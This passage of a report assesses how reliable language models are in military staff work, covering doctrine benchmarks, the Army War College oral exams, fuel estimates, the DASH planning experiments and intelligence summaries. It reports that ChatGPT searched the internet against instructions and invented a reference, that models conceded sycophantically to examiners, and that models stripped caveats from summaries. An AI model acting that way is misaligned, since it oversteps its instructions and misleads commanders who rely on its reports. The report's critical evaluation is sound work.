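An assistant whose search finds nothing may answer from what its model learned in training, so it matters how much doctrine models retain. The Army's early work on this is now mostly of historical interest. Ruiz and Sell (2024), in *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Open-Source Large Language Models for the Army Domain*, describe TRACLM, a family of small models that the Army's Research and Analysis Center (TRAC) trained on more than 4,300 unclassified Army documents. To measure the results, they built MilBench, a set of tests that includes 577 multiple-choice questions from the military academy at West Point and the Army's Command and General Staff College.

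The three generations of TRACLM scored 31%, 58% and 70% on those questions. Llama 3 8B, a general-purpose model without the Army training, scored 73%. Specialized training taught the models some doctrine, but a newer general model could match the result. The test's staff college questions came from online study guides that included outdated questions, so a model with current knowledge could lose marks for correct answers.

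Ruiz and Sell also noticed that the third TRACLM hallucinated more as a conversation approached the longest text it could handle, about 3,000 words. They report this as an impression, without a measurement. The length limit matters for retrieval because the retrieved passages take up part of that space. Newer models can handle far longer texts, but too many passages may still cause problems. Ruiz and Sell planned to add a test of retrieval to MilBench.

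Newer models do much better on multiple-choice tests. Johns and colleagues wrote 519 questions from the law of war, the rules of engagement and the Joint Ethics Regulation, using language models to draft them and people to check them. They gave the tested models no documents. The best, Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4o, averaged 95.4%, and the weakest averaged 81.1%. Random guessing among the three options would average 33%.

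Some of the wrong options are easy to reject. In a question about an attack expected to kill 15 civilians, one option is that any civilian casualty makes an attack unlawful, and another is that civilians have no protection at all. The remaining, more nuanced option is correct. Johns and colleagues also count every refusal as a failure, the kind of scoring that Kalai and colleagues blame for encouraging models to guess.

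Park and colleagues tested models on the same subject matter with both multiple-choice and written-answer questions. The questions come from US doctrine and defense news, and the models apparently answered from memory. GPT-5 chose the correct option 92% of the time, but when it had to write its own answers, it averaged 73 out of 100 for correctness. Another language model graded the written answers and gave partial marks, so the score doesn't mean that 27% of them were false. The written score is closer to real use, because a staff officer doesn't supply four options with one guaranteed to be right.

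Their own model showed a similar pattern. Training on military texts halved its share of wrong multiple-choice answers, from 28% to 14%, but raised its correctness score on written answers only from 55 to 61, so it evidently improved more at recognizing doctrine than at stating it.

| Test | Questions | Best model | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MilBench, Ruiz and Sell | 577 multiple-choice, Army exams | Llama 3 8B | 73% |
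| ARMOR 2025, Johns and colleagues | 519 multiple-choice, law and ethics | Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4o | 95% |
| SALUTE, Park and colleagues | 973 multiple-choice, doctrine and news | GPT-5 | 92% |
| SALUTE, Park and colleagues | 2,638 written answers, doctrine and news | GPT-5 | 73 out of 100 for correctness |

GPT-5's scores may be inflated because Park and colleagues used GPT-5 to decide which questions to keep. Questions on which it disagreed with the answer key were less likely to be kept. Five people from a defense company checked 400 of the questions and found them acceptable, though a question could pass while failing one criterion.

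### Oral examinations at the Army War College

An oral examination can catch a model inventing a source, which a multiple-choice test cannot do. In February and March 2026 the Army War College, which educates senior officers, examined four commercial models by voice (Boyce, Nagl and Wheaton, 2026, *Can AI Pass the US Army War College?*). The test is also called MilBench but is unrelated to TRAC's multiple-choice questions.

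The college used the oral examination that its own students take after their core courses. Three faculty panels examined each model, with eight examiners in all. They asked two or three questions from the official list of 12 and followed up with questions of their own. They graded the models on course concepts, strategic thinking and communication. The models had no syllabus or readings and were told so in the opening prompt.

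All four passed. The grades below are averages on a scale where 4.33 is an A-plus, 4.0 an A and 3.0 a B.

| Model | Average grade | Errors and lapses |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.98 | made a planning error and conceded it when challenged |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 3.38 | invented a reference to the college's curriculum; described an outdated acquisition process as current; searched the internet against instructions |
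| Grok 4.2 | 3.38 | no specific false statement named |
| Gemini 3.1 | 3.28 | named the Army's operational concept as the joint one |

ChatGPT passed only when its grades were combined. Its lowest category grade was a B-minus, and the college requires at least a B in every category.

Claude's lead appeared in all three panels and is probably real, but the reported statistics make it look more certain than it is. Boyce and colleagues treated each category grade as a separate observation, although several came from the same conversation. Their sample sizes also add up to 57, but their test uses 58. The examiners knew they were grading machines, and some conversations lasted only 15 minutes.

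The errors closely resemble those of a system that searches documents, even though the college supplied none. The outdated acquisition process is the same kind of mistake as the doctrine directorate's outdated manual. Gemini confused one service's concept with the joint force's. ChatGPT cited course material that it did not have, as a model may do when a search returns nothing. It also searched the internet despite an instruction similar to "answer only from these manuals", so such instructions may not reliably restrict a model to its sources.

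Boyce and colleagues did not count the models' factual claims or errors, so their study gives no hallucination rate. The grades can't be used to estimate one either, because factual accuracy was not a separate category. ChatGPT averaged a B-plus even though the experts grading it knew it had invented a reference.

The examiners also noticed that all four models backed down when challenged. When one examiner questioned Claude's planning error, it immediately replied, "Of course. You're right." The examiner was right in that case, but an officer who checks a doctrine answer by objecting to it will learn little if the model also agrees with unsound objections. Reading the cited paragraph in the current edition of the manual is a better test.

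## How reliable are the numbers and plans in staff work drafted by a model?

A fuel figure in a staff estimate is harder to check than a statement about doctrine, which an officer can look up in the manual, because the figure is calculated from several other numbers. No armed force appears to have published an error rate for language models on such calculations. The best-known military figures come from the US Air Force's DASH experiments, in which 97% of the best tool's plans were viable, compared with 48% of plans made by people. The Air Force has not said whether that tool was a language model.

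### What can go wrong in an estimate or a plan

A staff estimate for supply lists what a force has, what it will need and the gap between the two. It combines facts (the brigade has 30 fuel trucks), assumptions (the bridge will stay open) and planning factors, which are standard rates for forecasting consumption, such as gallons per tank per hour. A course of action specifies which units will do what, where, when and with what support.

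In both documents, one statement feeds the next. A false sentence in a historical summary can leave the other sentences true, but a wrong truck count also spoils the figures for fuel delivered, for the distance the brigade can advance and perhaps for the date of the attack. These errors are also hard to spot by reading, since 225,000 gallons looks as reasonable as 150,000. Some invented examples:

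- Wrong units. A model treats a truck's capacity of 2,500 gallons as 2,500 litres, so each load appears to be about a quarter of its real size.
- A misread table. The model takes the fuel consumption of one vehicle from the row for another.
- An outdated planning factor. The model copies a rate correctly, but the rate belongs to an engine that the army has since replaced.
- Times that do not add up. A convoy that averages 30 km an hour has four hours to cover 200 km, which would take it nearly seven.
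- Forces that do not exist. The plan puts a fourth battalion in reserve, in a brigade that has three.

Models also supply numbers when they have nothing to calculate from. *Trust at Your Own Peril* (2025) describes asking a language model what an unmanned ground vehicle would cost. Without any justification, the model gave a price per vehicle far above that of the US Army's most expensive ground vehicles, such as the Abrams tank at about $15 million. Its estimate for buying and operating the whole fleet was only a fraction of its estimate for a single vehicle. It did not decline either question or warn that its numbers might be inaccurate. Each number might pass on its own, but comparing the two would have exposed the error, because a fleet cannot cost less than one of its vehicles.

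### A fuel estimate with one wrong number

Suppose a brigade needs 180,000 gallons of fuel tomorrow. It has 30 trucks that carry 2,500 gallons each, and the convoy timetable allows two lifts a day, a lift being one delivery run by all the trucks. They can deliver

30 × 2,500 × 2 = 150,000 gallons,

which is 30,000 gallons short. A model drafting the estimate misreads the timetable and uses three lifts:

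30 × 2,500 × 3 = 225,000 gallons.

The estimate now shows a surplus of 45,000 gallons, and its arithmetic is correct.

If the brigade burns fuel at a steady rate, it will run out after 20 hours. With a correct estimate, the logistics officer would have asked for six more trucks, since 36 trucks making two lifts deliver exactly 180,000 gallons. The false estimate implies that 24 trucks are enough, so the commander might lend six to another unit, which would cut deliveries to 120,000 gallons.

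An officer could catch this error without redoing the estimate. If a round trip takes eight hours, including loading and unloading, three lifts would fill the day and leave no time for rest or repairs. The officer could also work out how many lifts the plan needs, which is 180,000 ÷ (30 × 2,500) = 2.4. Two lifts are too few and three are enough, so the conclusion depends on the number of lifts, and the officer would check that against the timetable first. Software can do the same for every input by changing each one slightly and listing those that would reverse the conclusion.

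### What a calculator fixes

If a model calculates 37 × 2,450 × 3 by predicting tokens, as it does when it writes words, it may produce a plausible but wrong number. Developers address this with tool calling, in which the model writes out the calculation in a fixed format, ordinary software runs it and returns the result, and the model continues writing. This removes nearly all arithmetic errors, provided the model calls the tool and copies the result correctly.

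The calculator would not help with the fuel estimate, because it would return 225,000. It might even make matters worse if the draft included a note that software had verified the sums, since a reader could assume the lifts had been checked too.

Planning programs can do much more than a calculator. *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (2016) describes CADET, a program that predates today's language models. A planner enters the units with their locations and strengths, the routes and boundaries, and the activities and their timing. CADET then projects fuel and ammunition use and highlights any unit that will run critically low. The brigade needs such a warning, but whether it appears depends on what was entered. If a person or a language model enters three lifts, a program like this will not show a fuel shortage.

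Some planning programs can also report that no plan meets all the stated limits, which exposes some mistakes but not others. In *OptiRepair* (2026), a study of civilian supply chains, researchers wrote software that inserted ten kinds of error into correct planning models. For nine kinds, the software kept only cases that made the problem impossible to solve, so the planning program would report a failure. The tenth distorted the cost of holding stock, and the program returned a plan that was feasible but made no operational sense. Because the researchers chose these errors, the ratio of nine to one does not indicate how many real mistakes the program would report.

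One of the inserted errors set capacity far below demand, a contradiction that a program can detect. The capacity given for the third lift is too high, which makes the problem easier to solve, so the program finds no contradiction. Automatic checks of this kind therefore catch pessimistic mistakes better than optimistic ones, although optimistic mistakes are usually more dangerous for a force about to move.

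Someone also has to translate the written problem into the program's terms, and language models make mistakes when they do this. *ORThought* (2025) examined this step on civilian logistics problems. The models more often formulated a necessary element wrongly than left one out or added a baseless one. A reviewer checking for the required elements would find most of them present and would have to read each formula to find the errors.

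The best defense is probably to have the model retype as little as possible. Software can take the number of lifts directly from the timetable and show each input beside the result, with its unit and source. But the records may still be wrong. If six of the 30 trucks are in the workshop and nobody has updated the list, the estimate will match the list but be 30,000 gallons too high.

### Language models as planners

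*COA-GPT* (2024) was an early attempt to have a language model draft whole courses of action. Its designers put a knowledge base and a list of constraints into the prompt, and a person could then revise the drafts by giving the model feedback. This helps keep a plan close to the commander's intentions, but the model may still overlook a constraint in its prompt, much as ChatGPT searched the internet during the Army War College's examination despite instructions not to. A planning program, by contrast, rejects any plan that uses more fuel than is recorded as available.

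Research has moved slowly from single drafts to complete planning. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) noted that AI systems that follow doctrinal procedures and support the whole planning cycle remained largely unexplored.

Plans are also harder to score than calculations. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) points out that the usual benchmarks, which test factual recall, reasoning and coding, are poorly suited to military planning because its problems rarely have a single correct answer. A fuel total is right or wrong, but two very different attacks on the same hill may both work. Testing a plan therefore requires someone to judge whether it is workable.

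### The DASH experiments

The Air Force held three Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) events in 2025. In each two-week event in Las Vegas, software teams built tools for one decision that air battle managers make. Air battle managers are the officers and enlisted personnel who direct aircraft during an operation. Six companies and one Air Force team took part in each event except the first, which had four companies.

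| Event | Decision | Time with tools | Time without tools | Published accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-1, April | which actions are possible and permissible against an object, such as a target | one-seventh of the time without tools | not published | errors "on par" with people's, no rate |
| DASH-2, July | which weapon suits a target | about 8 seconds for 10 options | about 16 minutes for 3 options | about 70% valid for one tool, no rate for people |
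| DASH-3, September | which sequence of actions to take | under a minute | about 19 minutes | 97% viable for the best tool, 48% for people |

In DASH-1, US and Canadian battle managers worked through a simulated battle without the new tools, then a similar one with them. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), an official account, reports that the tools generated three times as many valid solutions. Practice may explain part of the gain, since the run with tools came second. An official described machine errors as on par with human error but gave no rate, so both could have been 5% or 40%. Even if the rates were equal, three times as many valid solutions would come with three times as many invalid ones.

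Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that in DASH-2, two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. If 70% of 6,000 solutions were valid, 1,800 would be invalid, and even at 90%, 600 would be. People cannot review 6,000 solutions in an hour. The tools ranked their suggestions, so the most useful figure would be how often the first few were valid, but the Air Force did not publish it.

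Col. John Ohlund, who directed the program, said a single change to one company's algorithm would have taken its tool from about 70% valid to more than 90%. That is a projection, as no published test used the changed version. If he is right, one fault caused at least two-thirds of the tool's errors. Developers can find and repair such a fault much more easily than they can stop a language model from inventing a different detail each time.

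Maj. Gen. Robert Claude of the Space Force gave the figures of eight seconds and 16 minutes, and acknowledged that some of the tools' options were not completely viable. He described the errors as subtle in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example of a plan that used an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud, which can block its sensor. The list of weapons and targets in such a plan looks normal, so a reviewer has to consider the weather to notice the error.

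The tools may have lacked weather data. Lt. Col. Shawn Finney, who commanded the unit that hosted the events, told DefenseScoop that some experiments produced inaccurate decisions because the Air Force had not supplied weather variables, which a person would consider automatically (*Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series*). So The War Zone's headline may be wrong to call these errors hallucinations in the sense of invented facts. They look more like the third lift in the fuel estimate, where the software calculated correctly from a bad description of the situation.

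### How much the 97% means

The DASH-3 result is impressive, but it compares the best tool with people in general. The Air Force did not publish the rates for the other tools or for the best human crew. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* also doesn't give the number of plans, so we can't tell how much of the gap between 97% and 48% could be chance, though it probably isn't all chance unless the sample was tiny.

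Ohlund gave several caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organizers deliberately put the operators under stress and gave them problems outside their normal training. Most had experience of air operations but also had to plan with space, cyber and naval forces. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The operators worked with unclassified approximations of the data they normally use. They and the AI tools received the same 20 or so pages of briefing documents, and the operators often forgot or misremembered the details.

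The company behind the best tool had also standardized all the figures, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form the software could use. This work prevents misread tables and wrong units, so the 97% partly measures how well people prepared the inputs. A staff in the field would have to do the same with reports that arrive late and contradict each other.

The DASH-3 simulation could not fully include weather, so people introduced its effects by hand, for example by declaring an airfield closed. The published figures do not show whether the best tool would have avoided sending an infrared-guided weapon into cloud.

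Ohlund said that his team observed no hallucinations. Henley defines hallucinations as "incorrect or irrelevant outputs" from AI, which might include the 3% of the best tool's plans that failed. The team evidently used a narrower definition, but nobody has published it. It is also unclear how many outputs the organizers examined. If 3% of outputs contained a hallucination, a team that checked 100 would have about a 5% chance of finding none, and a team that checked 20 would have about a 54% chance.

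### Whether the tools were language models

Some of the tools in DASH used language models, at least in part. Raft, one of the participating companies, described its platform as combining AI agents with "limited and large language models", according to Defense and Munitions' *Raft's agentic AI battle management capability showcased by US Air Force*. Raft also claims a 99% success rate in identifying and responding to hostile formations, but this is the company's own figure for a different task, so it is not directly comparable to the Air Force's 97%.

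Little is public about the other tools. Ohlund told SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’* that the Air Force specified the expected outputs and left the design entirely to industry. The Air Force did not name the companies in its results, so outsiders cannot match a score to a type of software. A tool that returned 300 ranked options per problem in an hour probably relied on conventional search and ranking for much of the work, perhaps with a language model to read messages or explain the choices, but this is a guess based on the volume of output.

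DASH therefore supports only the claim that purpose-built software with clean data can beat people working under stress on an unfamiliar planning task. It cannot support a claim that a chatbot writes sounder plans than a staff officer. A staff officer who pastes a situation report into a general-purpose chatbot has neither the purpose-built software nor the clean data.

### Who decided that a plan was viable

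Finney's unit, the 805th Combat Training Squadron, hosted the experiments, analysed the results and passed them to the program's leaders. Its own coders also entered a team. This did not necessarily bias the scores, but the Air Force has not published the criteria for "viability and tactical validity". It is also unknown whether the judges could tell which plans came from machines, or how often two judges would have agreed about the same plan. Agreement between judges matters a good deal because the human score was only 48%, and a strict definition of viability could penalize experienced officers for leaving out details that a crew would normally fill in.

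Later experiments have produced little evidence about accuracy. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) describes a May 2026 event, called MASH, in which the Air Force linked tools for the three DASH decisions. The operators acted as expert evaluators, with the developers sitting directly behind them. One captain reported completing five or six taskings in the time one had taken a week earlier. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, Ohlund said the data analysis was still under way and gave early trends only for speed and the number of options.

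Each tool's error rate matters more when tools are linked. If three tools are each right 97% of the time, and nobody corrects errors between steps, all three will be right about 91% of the time (0.97³). Generating courses of action is one of 13 steps that the Air Force's model requires for an executable plan. If each step were right 97% of the time, a plan would get through all 13 without an error about 67% of the time. These figures assume that errors are independent and that every step is equally hard, and neither assumption is likely to be exactly true. Human checks between steps would raise the figures.

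In the next experiment, in July 2026, software from the Air Force Research Laboratory measured each run in real time and showed the results to the operators and developers. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* does not give a viability rate. Ohlund said the program was moving towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Those are closer to what commanders face, and they will make any future viability rate depend even more on who judges the plans.

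## What gets lost when a model condenses an intelligence assessment?

A good intelligence assessment shows a commander how likely an event is, how strong the evidence is and which agency disagrees. A summary can leave out the evidence and the disagreement and still contain no false sentences. *Possible or Definite?* (Du, Lu and Qu, 2026) tested three language models on condensing or rewording hospital records and found that they kept the original degree of uncertainty less than half the time. Nobody appears to have published a comparable test on intelligence assessments.

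### Likelihood, confidence, sources and dissent

US analysts write under Intelligence Community Directive 203, set out in *Analytic Standards* (2015) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies. ODNI established the standards in 2007 and approved them again in 2015 and June 2023, according to its *IC Analytic Standards*.

The fixed words for likelihood are the core of estimative language, and the directive gives each a range.

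| Term | Equivalent term | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| almost no chance | remote | 1–5% |
| very unlikely | highly improbable | 5–20% |
| unlikely | improbable | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| likely | probable | 55–80% |
| very likely | highly probable | 80–95% |
| almost certain | nearly certain | 95–99% |

Confidence measures how well the evidence and reasoning support the judgment. An analyst can have high confidence that a tossed coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, but low confidence that a coup has a 50% chance of happening because the only evidence is a rumor.

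Readers often confuse confidence with likelihood, so the directive bars analysts from putting both in the same sentence. This rule does not make the confidence levels themselves clear. A study completed in 2019 and released by ODNI in 2024 (National Intelligence University, 2024) found that the agencies agreed on three levels (high, moderate and low) but not on the criteria for them. All of them looked mainly at the quality of the sources, while some also weighed the number of assumptions or the risk of deception. "Low confidence" therefore means little without the analyst's reason for it.

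Under the directive, analysts should also describe the quality of their sources, separate reported information from their own judgments, and point out significant disagreements between agencies.

### One paragraph, condensed twice

This assessment is invented:

> We assess that the 4th Brigade is likely to cross the river within 72 hours. We have low confidence in this judgment because it rests on a single human source, who heard of the plan secondhand. Imagery shows 12 bridging vehicles near the river, but the brigade also moved them there for last year's exercise. Agency B judges that a crossing is unlikely and that the brigade is preparing for another exercise.

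A model condenses it for a daily summary:

> The 4th Brigade is likely to cross the river within 72 hours. A human source reported the plan, and imagery shows 12 bridging vehicles near the river. One agency disagrees.

Another model condenses the daily summary for the commander's morning brief:

> The 4th Brigade is likely to cross the river within 72 hours. Imagery shows 12 bridging vehicles near the river.

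| Element | Assessment | Daily summary | Morning brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | likely | likely | likely |
| Confidence | low, with the reason | lost | lost |
| Human source | only one, secondhand | "a human source" | lost |
| Bridging vehicles | there for last year's exercise too | 12 vehicles | 12 vehicles |
| Dissent | Agency B: unlikely, an exercise | "one agency disagrees" | lost |

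Every sentence in the brief agrees with the assessment, but the commander is left thinking that an attack is likely and that photographs seem to confirm it. In the assessment, the same photographs fitted an exercise equally well, and one agency judged an attack "likely" while the other judged it "unlikely". The midpoints of the probability ranges for those terms are 67.5% and 32.5%, so a reader who gave the two agencies equal weight would have put the chance of an attack at about even.

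The second model could not have restored the low confidence level, because the text it received no longer mentioned it. The directive's rule about separate sentences may make this loss more common, because it puts the confidence level in its own sentence, which a model can drop and still leave a grammatical and accurate paragraph.

### How often models drop the doubt

Medical records are the closest civilian match to intelligence assessments for which good measurements exist, because doctors also express degrees of doubt ("possible pneumonia", "cannot exclude"). Du and colleagues collected 1,200 clinical documents and marked 9,184 phrases that set the degree of certainty about a finding. Three models from 2025 then summarised the documents for a colleague taking over the patient or rewrote them in plain language. Without special instructions, the models turned roughly two in five of the marked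 findings into definite statements. Most of the errors made findings sound more certain than they did in the original.

Du and colleagues used fixed word patterns to find the phrases. Two of them checked a sample and found that only 82% of the extractions were correct, so some of the measured loss is probably noise in the labels. But noise would not explain a consistent drift towards certainty.

Shortening only partly explains why a summary's certainty differs from its source's. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) found that models paraphrasing or simplifying text changed its certainty even when the new version was within one word of the original's length. When chest X-ray reports were rewritten repeatedly, their certainty shifted while a standard measure of similarity in meaning stayed high. Software that checks a summary by its overall similarity to the source would probably miss such shifts.

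Condensing may be especially likely to remove spoken expressions of doubt. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) found that condensing transcripts of Japanese videos mainly removed conversational hedges, while formal ones held steady or rose slightly. If the same happens with intelligence assessments, a condensed debriefing would lose an informant's "I think" or "maybe" but keep the analyst's "likely."

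Models also widen claims. In Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, ten models produced 4,900 summaries of scientific texts, and the two researchers looked for three kinds of broadening. Each has a military counterpart (the examples here are invented):

- A statement about some cases becomes a statement about all. "Two of five prisoners reported short rations" becomes "enemy troops are short of rations".
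- The past becomes the present. "The battery was at the quarry on Tuesday" becomes "the battery is at the quarry".
- A finding becomes a recommendation. "The northern route had fewer mines" becomes "convoys should use the northern route".

Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion of one of these kinds. The newer models' summaries contained more of these conclusions, and telling the models to avoid inaccuracies often increased the number further.

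| Model | Summaries with a broad conclusion, simple request | Same, when told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

The differences between the Claude models and the original abstracts were not statistically significant. These figures are not hallucination rates, because a broad claim can be true and some of the broader claims still included words such as "may". The models tested are also more than a year old, but the differences between them are still useful to a buyer because the choice of model mattered more here than the wording of the request.

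News answers are a looser comparison, because the assistant searches for its sources as well as condensing them. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), from the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, describes a test with the BBC in which journalists from 22 such broadcasters judged answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. According to the EBU (2025) press release, 45% of answers had at least one significant problem, 31% had serious sourcing problems and 20% had major errors of accuracy. The higher rate of sourcing problems should concern intelligence readers. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, notes that the share of answers to questions about BBC news with significant problems fell from 51% to 37% in less than a year. It adds that some answers presented opinion or satire as fact.

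### Whether "possible" means the same to a model

A model that keeps a probability word may still interpret it differently from the analyst who chose it, which matters when the model replaces one such word with another. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, combined psychological studies into a list of 115 expressions with the average probability people attach to each. They had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 answer test questions using such expressions. In seven of eight combinations of model and test, the human values predicted correct answers better than chance, so the models' usage overlaps with people's. But the models often attached much less doubt to words such as "possible" than people do.

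If such a model shortens a sentence containing "a possible chemical weapons site", it could easily change "possible" to "probable" or drop the adjective, and by its own usage the change would be small. Nobody has tested this step directly on the directive's terms. But *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) used the kind of vocabulary that intelligence agencies have long studied, and found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 matched human readings of some words but not others.

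Duan and colleagues cite *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024) as evidence that a model's prior knowledge about a statement also affects how it interprets a probability word in that statement. An analyst who writes that a country is "unlikely" to have restarted a weapons program is often correcting a common belief. The model's training text includes years of news reports about that program, which could affect how it interprets "unlikely".

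One possible explanation for the drift towards certainty is post-training, when people rate a model's answers and may prefer confident ones. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest this cause but did not test it. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026), a study of how models communicate risk, reviews work that fits the suggestion, including a study in which models explaining their reasoning reported 94% confidence on average, regardless of the quality of the explanation.

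### What has been tested on intelligence work

Intelligence agencies were using models to summarise material well before these studies appeared. *On Large Language Models in National Security Applications* (2024) reports that thousands of US analysts used Osiris, a CIA tool that writes annotated summaries of open-source material. It also describes a US Pacific Air Forces team that used a model to condense mission reports for commanders, a job that otherwise took several people and weeks of work. The article reports the time saved but does not count lost caveats for either tool.

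In *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024) at the Alan Turing Institute's security centre studied the readers of assessments rather than the summaries. They interviewed or ran focus groups with 30 people, including British analysts and officials, then put 16 senior officials through a simulated election-security crisis with fictitious results from an imaginary classification system. The officials trusted AI more to identify events than to explain causes, and trusted its findings more when non-AI sources supported them. A summary that hides a single-source caveat therefore removes information they relied on to judge a finding.

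The closest thing to a test on intelligence reports comes from cyber investigation. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey of published systems, sets a standard that requires traceable claims, calibrated confidence, visible disagreements between sources and review by an analyst. It found no study that showed a system meeting the whole standard. In one evaluation it covers, models could draft structured reports, but none wrote an acceptable report on complicated questions about who was behind an attack, and conveying confidence was among the weak points.

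A model's uncertainty about its summary also differs from the analysts' uncertainty about their evidence. Nicholas Clark, a former special operations intelligence officer, warned in CTC Sentinel (2025) that language models do not indicate how certain they are, although commanders routinely ask analysts for this. Some researchers are trying to add such indications, but the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory found it unclear how analysts use them. If a summary says "low confidence", the reader needs to know which kind of uncertainty it means.

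### The 2002 white paper on Iraq

People dropped caveats when condensing intelligence assessments long before language models existed. In October 2002 the US intelligence community completed a classified estimate of Iraq's weapons programs and, within days, published an unclassified white paper on the same subject. The Senate Intelligence Committee compared the two in its 2004 report on prewar intelligence.

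The classified estimate introduced many conclusions with "we judge" or "we assess". The white paper removed these phrases, so judgments read as facts. The estimate also stated that there was little specific information about Iraq's chemical weapons stockpile before giving its probable size. The white paper gave a probable size without that caveat.

The white paper also left out the Air Force intelligence staff's objection to the claim that Iraq was developing drones mainly to deliver chemical and biological agents. It did mention that some specialists thought the aluminium tubes Iraq was trying to buy were for conventional weapons, but not that the Department of Energy, which had the government's leading experts on the centrifuges in question, was among the doubters. "Some specialists" was accurate, but a reader who knew who they were would have weighed the claim very differently.

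The estimate was wrong about the weapons, so condensing it better would not have corrected it. The National Intelligence University study adds that its confidence language was unexplained, so part of the confusion was in the original. Hughes and colleagues recount a similar problem in Britain, where the Butler Review of 2004 found that several key judgments on Iraq did not reflect the limits of the intelligence behind them.

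### Do models lose more than people do?

Language models are probably more likely than careful specialists to include broad conclusions in a summary. Peters and Chin-Yee also collected expert summaries of 100 medical articles from a journal-digest service for doctors. Those summaries were not significantly more likely than the articles to contain broad conclusions. When GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek summarized the same articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times as high as in the expert summaries. If 20% of the expert summaries had contained a broad conclusion, for example, about 55% of the models' summaries would have.

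*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) found that human summaries across several subjects were still more informative and faithful than models' when judges set fluency aside. Older studies had rated models' news summaries on par with people's, but a general rating can easily miss that a summary has dropped a hedge.

A comparison between models and rushed or partisan writers could have a different result. Doctors wrote the digest for other doctors and had no stake in a stronger conclusion, while the white paper's editors were working days before Congress voted on a war. Nobody has measured how many caveats tired watch officers drop, and they are often the people a model would replace.

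The volume of summaries also makes it harder to notice what they lose. People edited one white paper, and a committee could later compare it line by line with the estimate. A model may condense hundreds of reports a night, and few readers will open the originals. But a force can test a model on a thousand old reports before trusting it, which it cannot do with a watch officer.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

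Asking the model to be careful is the easiest remedy, but a weak one. In the Peters and Chin-Yee study, telling models not to introduce inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion, although it seemed to help Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Du and colleagues told models to keep hedged statements hedged, and even this more specific instruction did not fully prevent the distortion.

Fixed fields attack the problem at the point where the loss occurs. The summary has a box each for judgment, confidence and dissent, and the software refuses to send it with a box empty. The invented assessment would become:

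> Judgment: 4th Brigade likely to cross within 72 hours. Confidence: low (one secondhand source). Dissent: Agency B, unlikely (exercise).

That takes 19 words, one fewer than the misleading morning brief, so the omissions were not needed to keep the brief short. The evidence for fixed fields is indirect. Hughes and colleagues recommend standard wording for AI-related caveats, with technical detail available on request, but they base this on interviews and the exercise. No published trial shows that fixed fields reduce losses in intelligence summaries. A model could also fill in a field wrongly, or write "none" under dissent because the text it received already omitted the dissent.

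Copying the key judgments word for word protects the likelihood term, and ordinary software can confirm that the copy is exact. Models have been found to alter certainty even when they barely change a text's length, which is a good reason to prefer copying to paraphrase. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) repeatedly passed texts through a model, mostly by translating them back and forth, and found that tighter instructions reduced the damage. But quoting only the first sentence of the invented assessment would repeat the morning brief's fault, so the quotation has to include the confidence sentence and the dissent.

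Each summary should also start from the original assessment, never from another summary. The model's temperature, which controls how much chance enters its choice of words, should be low. In the Peters and Chin-Yee study, the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at a temperature of zero than at 0.7.

Reviewers can also work from a list of questions. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) has six about certainty, including whether the summary leaves out words such as "may" and whether it turns one party's claim into a general consensus. A reviewer who asks the second question would catch a missing dissent, provided they have the original to compare.

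An intelligence agency could fairly easily measure what its summariser leaves out by running a few hundred old assessments through it and counting how many likelihood terms, confidence levels and dissents remain in the summaries. Directive 203 limits analysts to a short list of likelihood terms, so a simple word search can find them, much as Du and colleagues found doctors' hedges without using a language model.

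## What do models invent when they transcribe or translate foreign speech and documents?

When software transcribes an intercepted call and a model translates the transcript, either step can add fluent sentences that nobody spoke. In civilian tests, speech models did this in about 1% of clear English recordings, roughly 17% to 20% of telephone utterances, and, for most models, at least 25% of recordings without speech. The fullest public accounts of military use concern Israel, and they describe individual mistakes without giving an error rate.

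### How a speech model writes a sentence nobody spoke

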